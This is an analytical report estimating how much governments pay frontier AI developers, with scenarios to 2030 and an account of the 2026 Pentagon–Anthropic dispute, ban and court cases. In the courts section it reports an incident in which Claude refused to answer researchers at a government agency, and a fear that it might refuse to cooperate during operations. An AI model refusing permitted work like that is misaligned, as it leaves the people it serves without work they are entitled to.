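OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the new agreement, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI waives its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, charges half price for usage, and requires no minimum commitment. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible.

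If OpenAI charged its waived fee of $15 a month, or $180 a year, seats for the 3.5 million federal employees covered by GSA's AI deals would cost $630 million a year. Seats for all 23 million public employees would cost about $4.1 billion. OpenAI will receive none of this money, so multiplying the list price by the eligible workforce would overstate government spending by billions of dollars.

The two figures also overstate the revenue OpenAI gave up. More than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and their seats would cost $180 million a year at list price. Most of the other 22 million have never had a seat, and their employers would not buy one for every teacher and police officer. Large customers also usually negotiate a discount.

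OpenAI's revenue from the agreement depends entirely on usage. If an employee uses $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, the agency pays $5, or $60 a year. At that rate, all 3.5 million federal employees would bring in $210 million a year, and one million would bring in $60 million. Average usage could be much higher if agencies start giving the models long automated tasks, which use far more tokens than a conversation, and much lower if most employees only ask an occasional question.

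OpenAI limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage", which might exclude models that agencies use through another company's cloud. Verified government cyber defenders pay half price for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's security service, but the full commercial price for Daybreak Red, the version for advanced vulnerability research.

Each agency places and funds its own order, so GSA has not committed any money on agencies' behalf. A single buyer who controlled a $500 million order could influence developers by attaching conditions to it. Under this agreement, the government's spending is split among thousands of small agency decisions, and GSA's influence comes mostly from setting the terms on which agencies buy.

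### What the $1.4 billion of savings measures

GSA claims that OneGov has saved the federal government about $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion comes from AI agreements. These figures are estimates of what agencies avoided paying, not of what they spent.

A GSA official told FedScoop that the limited-time introductory AI offers alone had saved $1.4 billion. In its *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025), GSA asks companies proposing a deal to clearly state their "projected cost savings/avoidance". The total is therefore probably the sum of the differences between list and promotional prices, and at least part of it probably came from the vendors' own projections.

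The size of the number fits that reading. Spread over 3.5 million employees, $1.4 billion is $400 each, a little more than the price of two one-year ChatGPT subscriptions at $15 a month ($180 a year). Several developers made offers to the same agencies, so an employee with access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could be counted three times.

At list prices, agencies would have bought far fewer than three chatbot seats per federal employee, so the true saving and developers' lost revenue are both less than $1.4 billion. That figure is still useful as a rough ceiling on what civilian agencies might pay for the same access if developers ever charged full price.

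### Purchases that the records miss

The visible payments to developers are small partly because the public databases are bad at recording them.

The Pentagon made its 2025 awards as "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that it favours for prototypes and that falls outside the standard federal purchasing rules. Poulson explains that these agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending, the main public website for federal spending. Another government database used to show them to anyone, but in early 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to a system where they must log in to see contracts such as Cyber Command's with OpenAI. Someone searching USAspending could therefore conclude that the Pentagon paid OpenAI or Anthropic nothing under the 2025 agreements.

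Purchases through resellers hide more of the spending, because the official record may name only the reseller. A GSA official explained at a webinar covered by FedScoop that the federal government has traditionally bought commercial technology through resellers that each negotiate separately with agencies. GSA now says it wants to deal directly with the companies that make the products, which would make future spending easier to see. But OpenAI's new agreement still lets agencies buy through resellers and cloud marketplaces.

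Defence and intelligence agencies rely on intermediaries even more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, U.S. intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through partners' platforms since March 2025. One partner is Palantir. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* notes that in 2025 Anthropic joined a Palantir programme that handles the security approvals vendors need to sell to the government. Palantir earned $2.4 billion from government contracts that year. Some of that paid for Claude, but the amount isn't clear from Palantir's total.

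Contractors who build software for agencies also buy models. The court describes an Anthropic partner that had a contract worth several million dollars a year and used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That commercial contract may be worth more than the $2 million the Pentagon is known to have obligated to Anthropic directly. Some of it may not be government demand, since the partner may also use Claude for private customers.

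Federal rules call for contractors to report payments to their own suppliers, which in principle would show these purchases, but the reports are hard to trust. Poulson describes how a security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, inserted two fake $1 payments to OpenAI into the official databases to show that it was possible, and told the authorities. Both entries were still there when Poulson wrote.

Widespread use of a model in government doesn't prove that governments spend much on it. According to the court record, about ten civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA, removed or blocked Claude after the president banned it in February 2026. Several of them may have been paying $1 for it.

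### Allied governments

Allied governments announce many AI partnerships, but only purchases add to American developers' revenue. An announcement can also be a statement of intentions or support for a domestic developer.

Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, which describe areas for cooperation but don't commit the government to buy anything. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the Ministry of Justice would give ChatGPT Enterprise to 2,500 civil servants. At the American list price of $15 per user per month, this would cost only about $450,000 a year. British intelligence and defence purchases may be larger and less visible.

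In Japan, the Digital Agency said in October 2025 that it would offer government staff an OpenAI model through its own assistant, Gennai. Because the agency runs the assistant, it is likely to pay by usage rather than per user, much as American agencies now do. In Australia, Anthropic has worked with the Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, according to Poulson. As an intelligence agency, the office is unlikely to publish what it pays.

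Other allies have focused more on domestic models. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral. In August 2025, Canada signed a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, and South Korea's government selected five domestic teams to build national models. Money for these companies can't compensate OpenAI or Anthropic for a costly training practice. It might also weaken these governments' position as customers of American developers, which have less to gain from a buyer committed to a local supplier.

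These examples are from 2025 and the start of 2026, and allied spending has presumably grown since. There is too little evidence to add it up country by country, so a rough allowance is better, such as a third of American spending in the middle case. Allies together have large public workforces, but the British and Japanese examples look like early deployments, and France, Canada and South Korea have directed some of their effort to domestic developers.

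### An annual estimate

The table estimates what governments would pay for frontier models over a year at late-2026 prices. The estimates include the share that resellers, cloud providers and contractors keep, so developers would receive less. They exclude drones, chips, data centres, research grants, general consulting and indirect demand, such as a defence contractor buying Claude for its own staff.

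| Payments per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements with developers | $10 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| Military platforms and intermediaries | $10 million | $100 million | $540 million |
| U.S. civilian, state and local agencies | $12 million | $120 million | $600 million |
| **United States** | **$32 million** | **About $300 million** | **About $1.4 billion** |
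| Allied governments | $3 million | $100 million | $700 million |
| **Total** | **About $35 million** | **About $400 million** | **About $2.1 billion** |

The low case uses little more than the documented payments. It adds up the initial obligations of $2 million each to OpenAI, Google and xAI (assuming xAI received the same as the others), the Cyber Command contract and the $10 million for Ask Sage. It treats all of these as one year's spending. For civilian, state and local agencies, it assumes one million users at $1 a month each. It then adds a tenth for allied governments.

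The high case assumes that spending on the three remaining Pentagon agreements reaches their full ceilings, which total $300 million a year, and that all 3 million people eligible for GenAI.mil have seats at the full $15 a month. It also assumes 5 million civilian, state and local users at $10 a month each after discounts, and that allies spend half as much as the United States.

In the middle case, the Pentagon spends a quarter of the remaining contract ceilings. The American government also pays $5 a month for each of the 1.7 million GenAI.mil users and for each of 2 million users elsewhere in government, which is about twice the number of government users OpenAI reports for ChatGPT alone. Spending by allied governments adds a third to the American total.

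The $5 monthly figure is the weakest part of the estimate. An agency would pay OpenAI that much for $10 of usage under the new terms, but no agency has published its average, and the Pentagon's prices may be quite different. Doubling the figure would raise the American total to about $520 million and the overall total to about $700 million.

The contract data suggest that the middle case is at least the right order of magnitude. Its figure of $300 million for the United States is about a tenth of the $2.9 billion a year that Denford and colleagues found for AI contracts of all kinds. That share seems plausible because consultancies and data-analytics companies win much of the work. The comparison is loose, though, since some model usage is bought through cloud contracts that don't mention AI.

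The low case is almost certainly too low, since it includes almost no spending through Palantir and the cloud companies, which the Pentagon was already using to access Claude. The high case depends on several unlikely assumptions, including that yearly spending under the three remaining Pentagon agreements is about fifty times the amount on record. Actual spending is probably between $150 million and $800 million a year. Classified purchases could push it above that range, because the intelligence agencies were among the first government users of these models and their budgets are secret.

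## What share of developers' revenue comes from governments, now and by 2030?

Anthropic earns less than 1% of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Mint carried the figure in early October 2026 from Reuters, which had seen the document. This is the most direct evidence on any frontier developer's government share, but the share could be anywhere from almost zero to just under 1%, and the dollar amount depends on which year and which sales the figure covers.

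### Which year and which sales

"Annual revenue" most naturally means the last complete year. Anthropic earned $4.59 billion in 2025, so on that reading agencies paid it less than $46 million. If Anthropic meant the twelve months to June 2026, its revenue was about $19.7 billion and the limit rises to $197 million. (That total takes the 2025 figure, removes the $1.16 billion from the first half and adds the $16.29 billion from the first half of 2026, using the numbers in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.)

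The federal ban can have lowered the share only if the figure covers months after late February 2026, when President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. If the figure is for 2025, governments were a tiny part of Anthropic's business before the dispute began. If it covers the year to June, four of the twelve months came after the order, and the share would probably have been higher without it. In June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Its payments may not have fallen by two-thirds, since some workflows use far more computing than others.

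The prospectus's figure for "government agency contracts" may also leave out a good deal of government money. Much of that money reaches Anthropic through Palantir, the cloud companies and other contractors, and Anthropic may well count a sale to Palantir as a contract with Palantir rather than with a government agency. If so, the government share as defined here is higher than the share in the prospectus and could exceed 1%.

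Anthropic also warned investors of possible "material revenue losses" from the ban and the Pentagon's designation. The warning makes more sense if Anthropic was worried mainly about losing commercial customers, because losing under 1% of revenue would hardly be material to a company that grew by 47% in one quarter.

### The $500 million forecast

Anthropic had given a much larger figure seven months earlier, when it sued the government in March 2026. In a sworn statement that Reuters summarised in The Standard, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business, put expected annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026 at more than half a billion dollars. Annual recurring revenue is a run rate that counts only repeating payments.

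At the time, the forecast $500 million was about 3% of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put the run rate above $19 billion in early March, up from roughly $14 billion a few weeks before. The forecast was 3.6% of $14 billion and 2.6% of $19 billion. By the end of July the run rate had passed $65 billion, so $500 million was less than 0.8% of it, and about 0.6% of the $80 billion estimated for the end of October.

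The forecast and the prospectus are therefore compatible. Commercial sales grew so quickly that the public-sector share would have dropped below 1% even if the ban had cost Anthropic nothing and public-sector sales had reached $500 million.

Even 3% probably overstates the government share in March. Ramasamy was describing what Anthropic expected during 2026, while the $19 billion was what it was already earning. A fair comparison would use the total run rate Anthropic expected for the same date, which was surely higher.

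Ramasamy also said the public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. If January's rate was no higher than the $500 million expected for the year, December's was at most $125 million, or 1.4% of the company's $9 billion run rate then. Public-sector sales were presumably smaller earlier in 2025, so a share below 1% for the whole year is plausible. A fourfold jump in one month looks like the result of one or two large contracts, so it is a poor guide to later growth.

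The forecast may have been generous. Anthropic was asking a court to halt the government's actions, and a bigger public-sector business meant a bigger injury. The statement attributed more than $150 million of recurring revenue to "existing and expected" Defense Department contracts, but only about $2 million is publicly recorded as obligated to Anthropic directly. Ramasamy also said the whole half-billion could shrink substantially or disappear if defence contractors cut ties. This suggests that much of it came through contractors, and some of that may have been indirect demand, for the contractors' own use.

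On the other hand, $500 million for Anthropic alone is more than the middle estimate of $400 million for all governments' payments to all developers. Classified purchases could explain part of the difference. The forecast may be too high, and the estimate may also be too low.

### What Anthropic's new government prices imply

Anthropic's $1 offer to federal agencies lasted until 31 October, a month longer than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a replacement that gives federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments 40% off usage with no minimum spend. Anthropic says the discounts should save the government an estimated $1 billion.

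Taken literally, that estimate implies that agencies would pay $1.5 billion, because if 40% of the list price is $1 billion, the full list price is $2.5 billion. That is about $690 million a year if spread over the 26 months to the end of 2028, when OpenAI's agreement expires, or $300 million a year over five years. Those amounts are 1% and 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

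The period is a guess because GSA gave no end date, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Savings estimates, including GSA's own total for its AI agreements, now about $1.6 billion, are also a poor guide to payments.

Government use of Claude seems to be growing faster than Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic reports that usage across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, while its total revenue grew about 13-fold. Between February and October, weekly users of Claude for Government grew about eightfold, while the company's revenue run rate grew nearly sixfold. Nobody has independently verified the usage figures, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Most of the growth happened while federal agencies could pay $1 per user, and some of them will use Claude less now that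 they are charged for every token.

### Estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI

Nobody publishes how government spending is split among the developers, so dividing the middle estimate of $400 million a year requires assumptions. OpenAI, Google and xAI are each assumed to get a third of the Pentagon money. Anthropic is assumed to get none of it, because an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company in September. Of the spending by American civilian agencies, states, cities and allied governments, OpenAI is assumed to get half, because it has a million government users, and Google and Anthropic a quarter each.

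On this split, Anthropic receives $55 million a year from governments, or a little under 0.1% of its $68 billion in revenue. Subtracting the $150 million tied to the Defense Department from the court forecast would give $350 million, or 0.5%. The rough midpoint, $200 million, is 0.3%. The upper limit is the prospectus's 1%, though sales through contractors might push the true share higher.

OpenAI has published no comparable figure, so its share is based entirely on estimated government purchases. The table compares these purchases with $40 billion, four times the company's reported third-quarter revenue.

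| Payments to OpenAI per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement and Cyber Command | $5.5 million | $25 million | $100 million |
| GenAI.mil | None | $34 million | $270 million |
| U.S. civilian, state and local agencies | $12 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| Allied governments | $1 million | $50 million | $350 million |
| **Total** | **About $19 million** | **About $170 million** | **About $1 billion** |
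| **Share of $40 billion** | **0.05%** | **0.4%** | **2.6%** |

The low column counts the amounts on the public record for OpenAI plus $1 a month for each of its million government users. The middle column follows the split above, so OpenAI gets a third of the payments for 1.7 million GenAI.mil users at $5 a month, and $5 a month for each of a million civilian agency users.

The high column assumes OpenAI collects its entire Pentagon ceiling of $100 million a year and half of the high estimates for everything else. Several unlikely things would have to happen at once, and the government share of its revenue would still be under 3%.

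OpenAI's accounts would probably show a smaller share than the middle column. If half of the $170 million came through cloud partners, and OpenAI booked only 20% of those sales, it would book about $100 million in total, or 0.25% of its revenue.

### Google, xAI, Meta and SpaceX

Government payments to Google and xAI can be estimated, but the revenue to divide them by cannot. Under the middle split, Google would receive about $114 million a year and xAI about $59 million. Google's government share would be above 1% if it sells less than about $11 billion of Gemini a year, and above 10% only if it sells less than $1.1 billion. For xAI, the thresholds are about $6 billion and $590 million.

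xAI may well have the highest government share of the five companies. It has the same Pentagon ceiling as its larger rivals and a place on the same military portal, but probably far fewer paying commercial customers. Its $59 million is uncertain, though, since military staff who can choose among Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are unlikely to use them equally. Google had the portal to itself for nearly nine months and probably gets more than a third of the use.

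The government share of Meta's revenue is close to zero. Meta has no agreement like the four that the Pentagon signed in 2025, and it earns nothing when an agency downloads one of its free models.

When SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed to go public, it described good relations with US government agencies as critical to its business and warned that it could lose existing business and future opportunities if those relations worsened, according to Mint. That concern presumably has much more to do with rockets and satellites than with Grok. Still, a government that wanted xAI to change how it trains models would be negotiating with a company that has other government business to protect, while Anthropic and OpenAI have little government business outside AI.

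| Developer | Annual revenue used | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion, gross | 0.1% | 0.3% | Just under 1% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion, probably net | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI together | $108 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Google | Unknown | – | Above 1% if Gemini sales are under $11 billion | – |
| xAI | Unknown | – | Above 1% if Grok sales are under $6 billion | – |
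| Meta | Unknown | – | About zero | – |

These shares use third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, because the purchase estimates assume late-2026 prices. The middle estimate of Anthropic's share would be 0.6% if it were based on the $35.3 billion in revenue the company booked in the twelve months to September.

### Three scenarios for 2030

For the share to rise, government purchases have to grow faster than commercial sales, which have themselves been growing extraordinarily fast.

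The best available forecast of government sales comes from the same court filing, in which Ramasamy said that Anthropic had projected its public-sector business to reach "multiple billions" of dollars within five years, or by early 2031. If that means $3 billion, governments would supply 10% of Anthropic's revenue only if its total revenue were $30 billion, which is less than it earned in the first nine months of 2026.

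Anthropic's spending commitments give some idea of how much revenue it is planning for. Financial Express reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If they run to 2033, as its agreement with Google does, they average around $125 billion a year. Anthropic could raise capital to cover part of this and may renegotiate some of the commitments, but signing them would be reckless unless it expected revenue well above today's $68 billion a year.

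The scenarios cover Anthropic and OpenAI together and start from $108 billion of annual revenue and about $370 million of government purchases.

| 2030 | Commercial boom | Forecasts hold | Government surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue | $800 billion | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| Yearly revenue growth | 65% | 47% | 17% |
| Government purchases | $4 billion | $6 billion | $21 billion |
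| Government share | 0.5% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

In the boom scenario, each company sells governments $2 billion a year, the lowest amount that "multiple billions" can mean. Government purchases are eleven times what they are now, but governments' share of developers' revenue is almost unchanged.

In the "forecasts hold" scenario, each company has $3 billion of government sales, which would require purchases to double every year for four years. That is possible, since the starting point is so low and agencies have only just begun to pay for what they use. OpenAI would also have to match a projection that its rival made during a lawsuit, before anyone knew how long the ban would last.

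In the surge scenario, government purchases grow quickly while commercial growth slows. Federal agencies spend $14 billion a year on the two companies' models, a tenth of the roughly $140 billion they now spend on all technology, and allied governments spend another $7 billion. Commercial sales grow by only about two-thirds in four years. Government purchases would have to nearly triple every year to reach these levels.

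The Pentagon's current plans don't suggest a surge in the government share of the two developers' revenue. If they had won all the software money in its 2026 AI budget, roughly a tenth of the total, that share would have risen by about 1.2 percentage points at today's revenue. The budget grew more than sevenfold in a year, so the figure could be very different by 2030, but another increase could also go mostly to drones.

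Allied governments could add to the total, but OpenAI's recent memorandum with Chile, like the British memoranda, contains no commitment to buy anything.

Governments' share of developers' revenue in 2030 will most likely be between 0.5% and 3%. It could be near the top of that range if government purchases exceed Anthropic's projection or commercial growth slows well before 2030, and above it if both happen on the scale of the surge.

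### What a 10% or 30% share would take

Anthropic and OpenAI earned about $27 billion between them in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year. A tenth of that is about $11 billion. The real requirement is slightly higher if the government money is new, because it also increases the total. If *C* is commercial revenue, *G* is government purchases and *s* is the government share, then

*G* = *C* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

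With *C* at about $108 billion, a 10% share takes $12 billion a year and a 30% share takes $46 billion.

Eleven billion dollars is about 8% of federal technology spending, which covers everything from tax systems to laptops. It is also nearly four times what agencies obligate each year under contracts that mention AI, and more than 80% of the Pentagon's AI budget, including drones.

It would come to about $260 a month for each of the 3.5 million federal employees covered by GSA's AI deals, or about $39 a month for each of the 23 million federal, state and local employees. At OpenAI's half price, $39 would buy $78 worth of usage at list prices, which is probably more than ordinary chatbot use would cost.

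The most plausible way for governments to reach 10% of developers' revenue is by buying long automated tasks, such as processing benefit claims or rewriting old software. An agency might pay for these with money that now goes to contractors or salaries, so government technology budgets would no longer limit total spending on AI. The growth of federal usage suggests that this shift has at least begun.

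Developers would still have to receive the money. In FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, a former Pentagon official points to an $821 million order that GSA gave Accenture Federal Services in June to integrate the Pentagon's War Data Platform. Reaching $11 billion would take about thirteen orders of that size every year, with every dollar going to Anthropic or OpenAI. The official argues that paying by the token runs against an April executive order, which made fixed-price contracts tied to performance the government's preferred way of buying, because a vendor earns more when a task uses more tokens, whatever the result. If agencies agreed, they would buy finished work from firms like Accenture, which would choose the models and keep much of the money.

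Growth in government purchases alone can't bring the share to 30%. At today's commercial revenue, that would take $46 billion, a third of all federal technology spending, and the amount needed rises as commercial sales grow. Commercial revenue would also have to fall. If governments bought $6 billion a year, as in the "forecasts hold" scenario, a 30% share would mean commercial sales of $14 billion, about an eighth of today's. Even with the surge's $21 billion, commercial sales would have to fall to $49 billion.

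A price war, a collapse in business demand, or a government decision to keep the most capable models off the open market might do that. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply, according to Mint. The department later lifted the restrictions. If they had lasted but exempted government users, agencies could have become the main buyers of those two models without spending more.

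## What happened when the US government stopped buying from Anthropic?

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which accounted for very little of Anthropic's revenue, demanded that the company change its terms. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the president and the defence secretary tried to cut it off from the government and from every company that sells to the military. This is the most direct test of how much a frontier developer fears losing government business, although the government's demand was very different from asking for a costly training practice.

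### The demand

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted those limits for more than a year and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance during that time. Anthropic had only the written terms to rely on, because once a partner had installed a model on military systems, Anthropic could not see how the military used it or switch it off.

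In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans.

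The Pentagon therefore had some influence as a customer. It probably supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but it got most of the changes it asked for. Those changes were easy to make because Anthropic only had to reword a contract, whereas adopting a burdensome training practice could weaken the product that every customer buys.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic was evidently prepared to lose the Pentagon's direct business.

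### The ban and the courts

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that already relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude for payroll.

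The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. Hegseth issued it under two procurement laws. Under the law that the California court reviewed, the designation barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. A Pentagon memo two days later gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the prohibition to contracts with defence companies.

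Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

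The two courts differed on whether a supplier must be hostile to count as a risk. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court held that the law before it required no malice, only a reasonable fear on Hegseth's part that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The California court was much less troubled by what seems to be the same incident. It involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

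Civilian agencies have been free to buy Claude since late March, but the Pentagon's exclusion has remained in force. The supply chain risk label before the appeals court stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported in April. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors who rely on Claude for federal work still face legal risk and disruption.

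On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

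There was no sign of a settlement by 20 November. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The government has nevertheless found Anthropic's models hard to give up. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. News reports in the California court's record say that NASA, which had just cut off at least some access to Claude, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in about April. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, did too. Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. A threat to stop buying is weaker when the buyer's staff want the product, and a government enforcing a condition on training would face the same temptation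 to make exceptions.

### What Anthropic said it would lose

In sworn statements filed with the lawsuit, Anthropic's executives predicted losses that depended heavily on how customers interpreted the ban. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who made the $500 million forecast, expected the $150 million or more of recurring revenue tied to Pentagon contracts to disappear immediately.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated how the ban could affect 2026 revenue depending on how customers interpreted it, according to extracts in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. If customers thought the ban covered only work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk. Defence contractors were more likely to fear that any dealings with Anthropic would jeopardise their government contracts. Rao thought this broader reading could cut revenue from them and other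 customers that depended on the Pentagon by 50% to 100%. He weighted each customer by how likely it was to take the broader view, and concluded that Anthropic's whole business could lose "multiple billions of dollars" that year.

If "hundreds of millions" means $300 million and "multiple billions" means $3 billion, fear among customers would have made the loss ten times larger. At Anthropic's run rate in early March, $150 million was 0.8% of revenue, $300 million was 1.6% and $3 billion was 16%. The Pentagon could threaten far more revenue than it supplied because it could also reduce demand from other customers.

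Rao's larger estimate is also the least reliable. Like Ramasamy's forecast, it supported Anthropic's case for relief, and the public extracts do not give the probabilities Rao assigned to customers. He was also forecasting what would happen if the ban stayed in place, but most of the ban did not.

### The customers who pulled back

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, gave the court examples, which The Standard listed from a Reuters summary. One partner that had used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival model, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in future revenue. The agency regulates medicines and has no military role, so the partner was presumably responding to the president's order to all agencies.

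Some of the other customers had no obvious government connection. Negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions ran into trouble, and another customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million because the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude.

These examples add up to about $300 million, roughly a tenth of a $3 billion loss. Only the $5 million reduction and the partner's existing contract were clearly lost when Smith made his statement. The rest, which was most of the money, was delayed, paused or hoped for, and some of those deals may have gone through after the injunction.

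Rao described how the fear spread. A major investor in Anthropic told him that the Pentagon had contacted several companies the investor held shares in to ask about their use of Claude. Law firms were sending clients alerts suggesting that defence contractors might want to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. A company that read such an alert could avoid having to work out what the law required by choosing another model, at least if a rival's model was nearly as good.

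Federal agencies also told their contractors to avoid Anthropic's products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members faced a compliance crisis over products that already contained work done with Claude's help. Replacing the model in such a product can require redesigning part of it, which makes the contractor less likely to switch back if the ban ends.

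### Revenue kept growing

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled from the first quarter, when the ban began, to the third. Its run rate at the end of October was about four times its level in early March. The table compares the March forecasts with what has happened since.

| Forecast in March 2026 | Size | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million of recurring revenue | Pentagon exclusion still in force, so probably lost, though some of the contracts were only expected |
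| All work for the Pentagon, including contractors' | Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Contractors still barred from using Claude on defence contracts; amount unknown |
| Whole business, if many customers took the broad reading | Multiple billions in 2026 | Injunction ended the broad ban after about four weeks; revenue of $33.24 billion in nine months |
| Investors' confidence | Higher cost of raising money | $81.3 billion raised in a stock-market listing |

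Investors' reaction is the clearest evidence against the forecasts. Rao had warned that nervous investors might leave Anthropic unable to pay for its next models. By March the company had raised more than $60 billion in total from outside investors. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, the most any company has raised this way, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares fell below their first-day closing price the next morning, when Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a risk. But they had already dropped from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 the day before, so his remarks can explain only part of the decline.

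The revenue figures are much weaker evidence that customers stayed. Anthropic was growing so fast that nobody could tell from its revenue alone whether it had lost even a very large amount of business. If the ban cost it $3 billion, split evenly between the second and third quarters, revenue would have grown by 176% and then 41% without the ban, compared with the actual 144% and 47%.

The injunction also came early, when Hegseth's announcement had been in force for about four weeks. The announcement had frightened customers with no military business, but companies often take longer than four weeks to replace a supplier, so many that had begun to reconsider Claude could keep using it. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would have fared if contractors had been under orders to avoid it all year.

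Departing customers may have been easy to replace. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests that it was struggling to serve its existing customers. If so, it could have sold the computing freed by departing customers to others who wanted more. The departures would have hurt more if demand had been weaker or Anthropic had had spare capacity.

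The dispute may even have won Anthropic customers. For weeks it was in the news as the company that had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance, which could appeal to private users and to foreign firms wary of the American government. How much of the growth came from such customers is unclear, because Anthropic's accounts don't show why people signed up. Any gain would offset some of the losses in Anthropic's total revenue, but the losses themselves would be just as large.

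OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, about the same as Anthropic's, but this is weak evidence that the remaining ban had little effect. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, so it may have gained some of the customers Anthropic lost. The two companies also have different mixes of consumers and businesses, and Anthropic cut its prices during the quarter.

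Anthropic still says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul, but no court has tested that figure. The actual loss was probably in the hundreds of millions, or roughly 1% to 3% of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic booked in nine months, because events came closest to Rao's narrow reading. Defence work for the Pentagon and its contractors remained closed to Anthropic, but a court order soon confirmed that most other customers were free to buy.

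### What carries over to a condition on training

The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model. Dropping the two limits would not have made Claude less capable, so Anthropic's refusal can't show how much capability a developer would give up for government business. The Pentagon also already used a separate product, Claude Gov, so Anthropic could have changed that product's terms without affecting anyone else.

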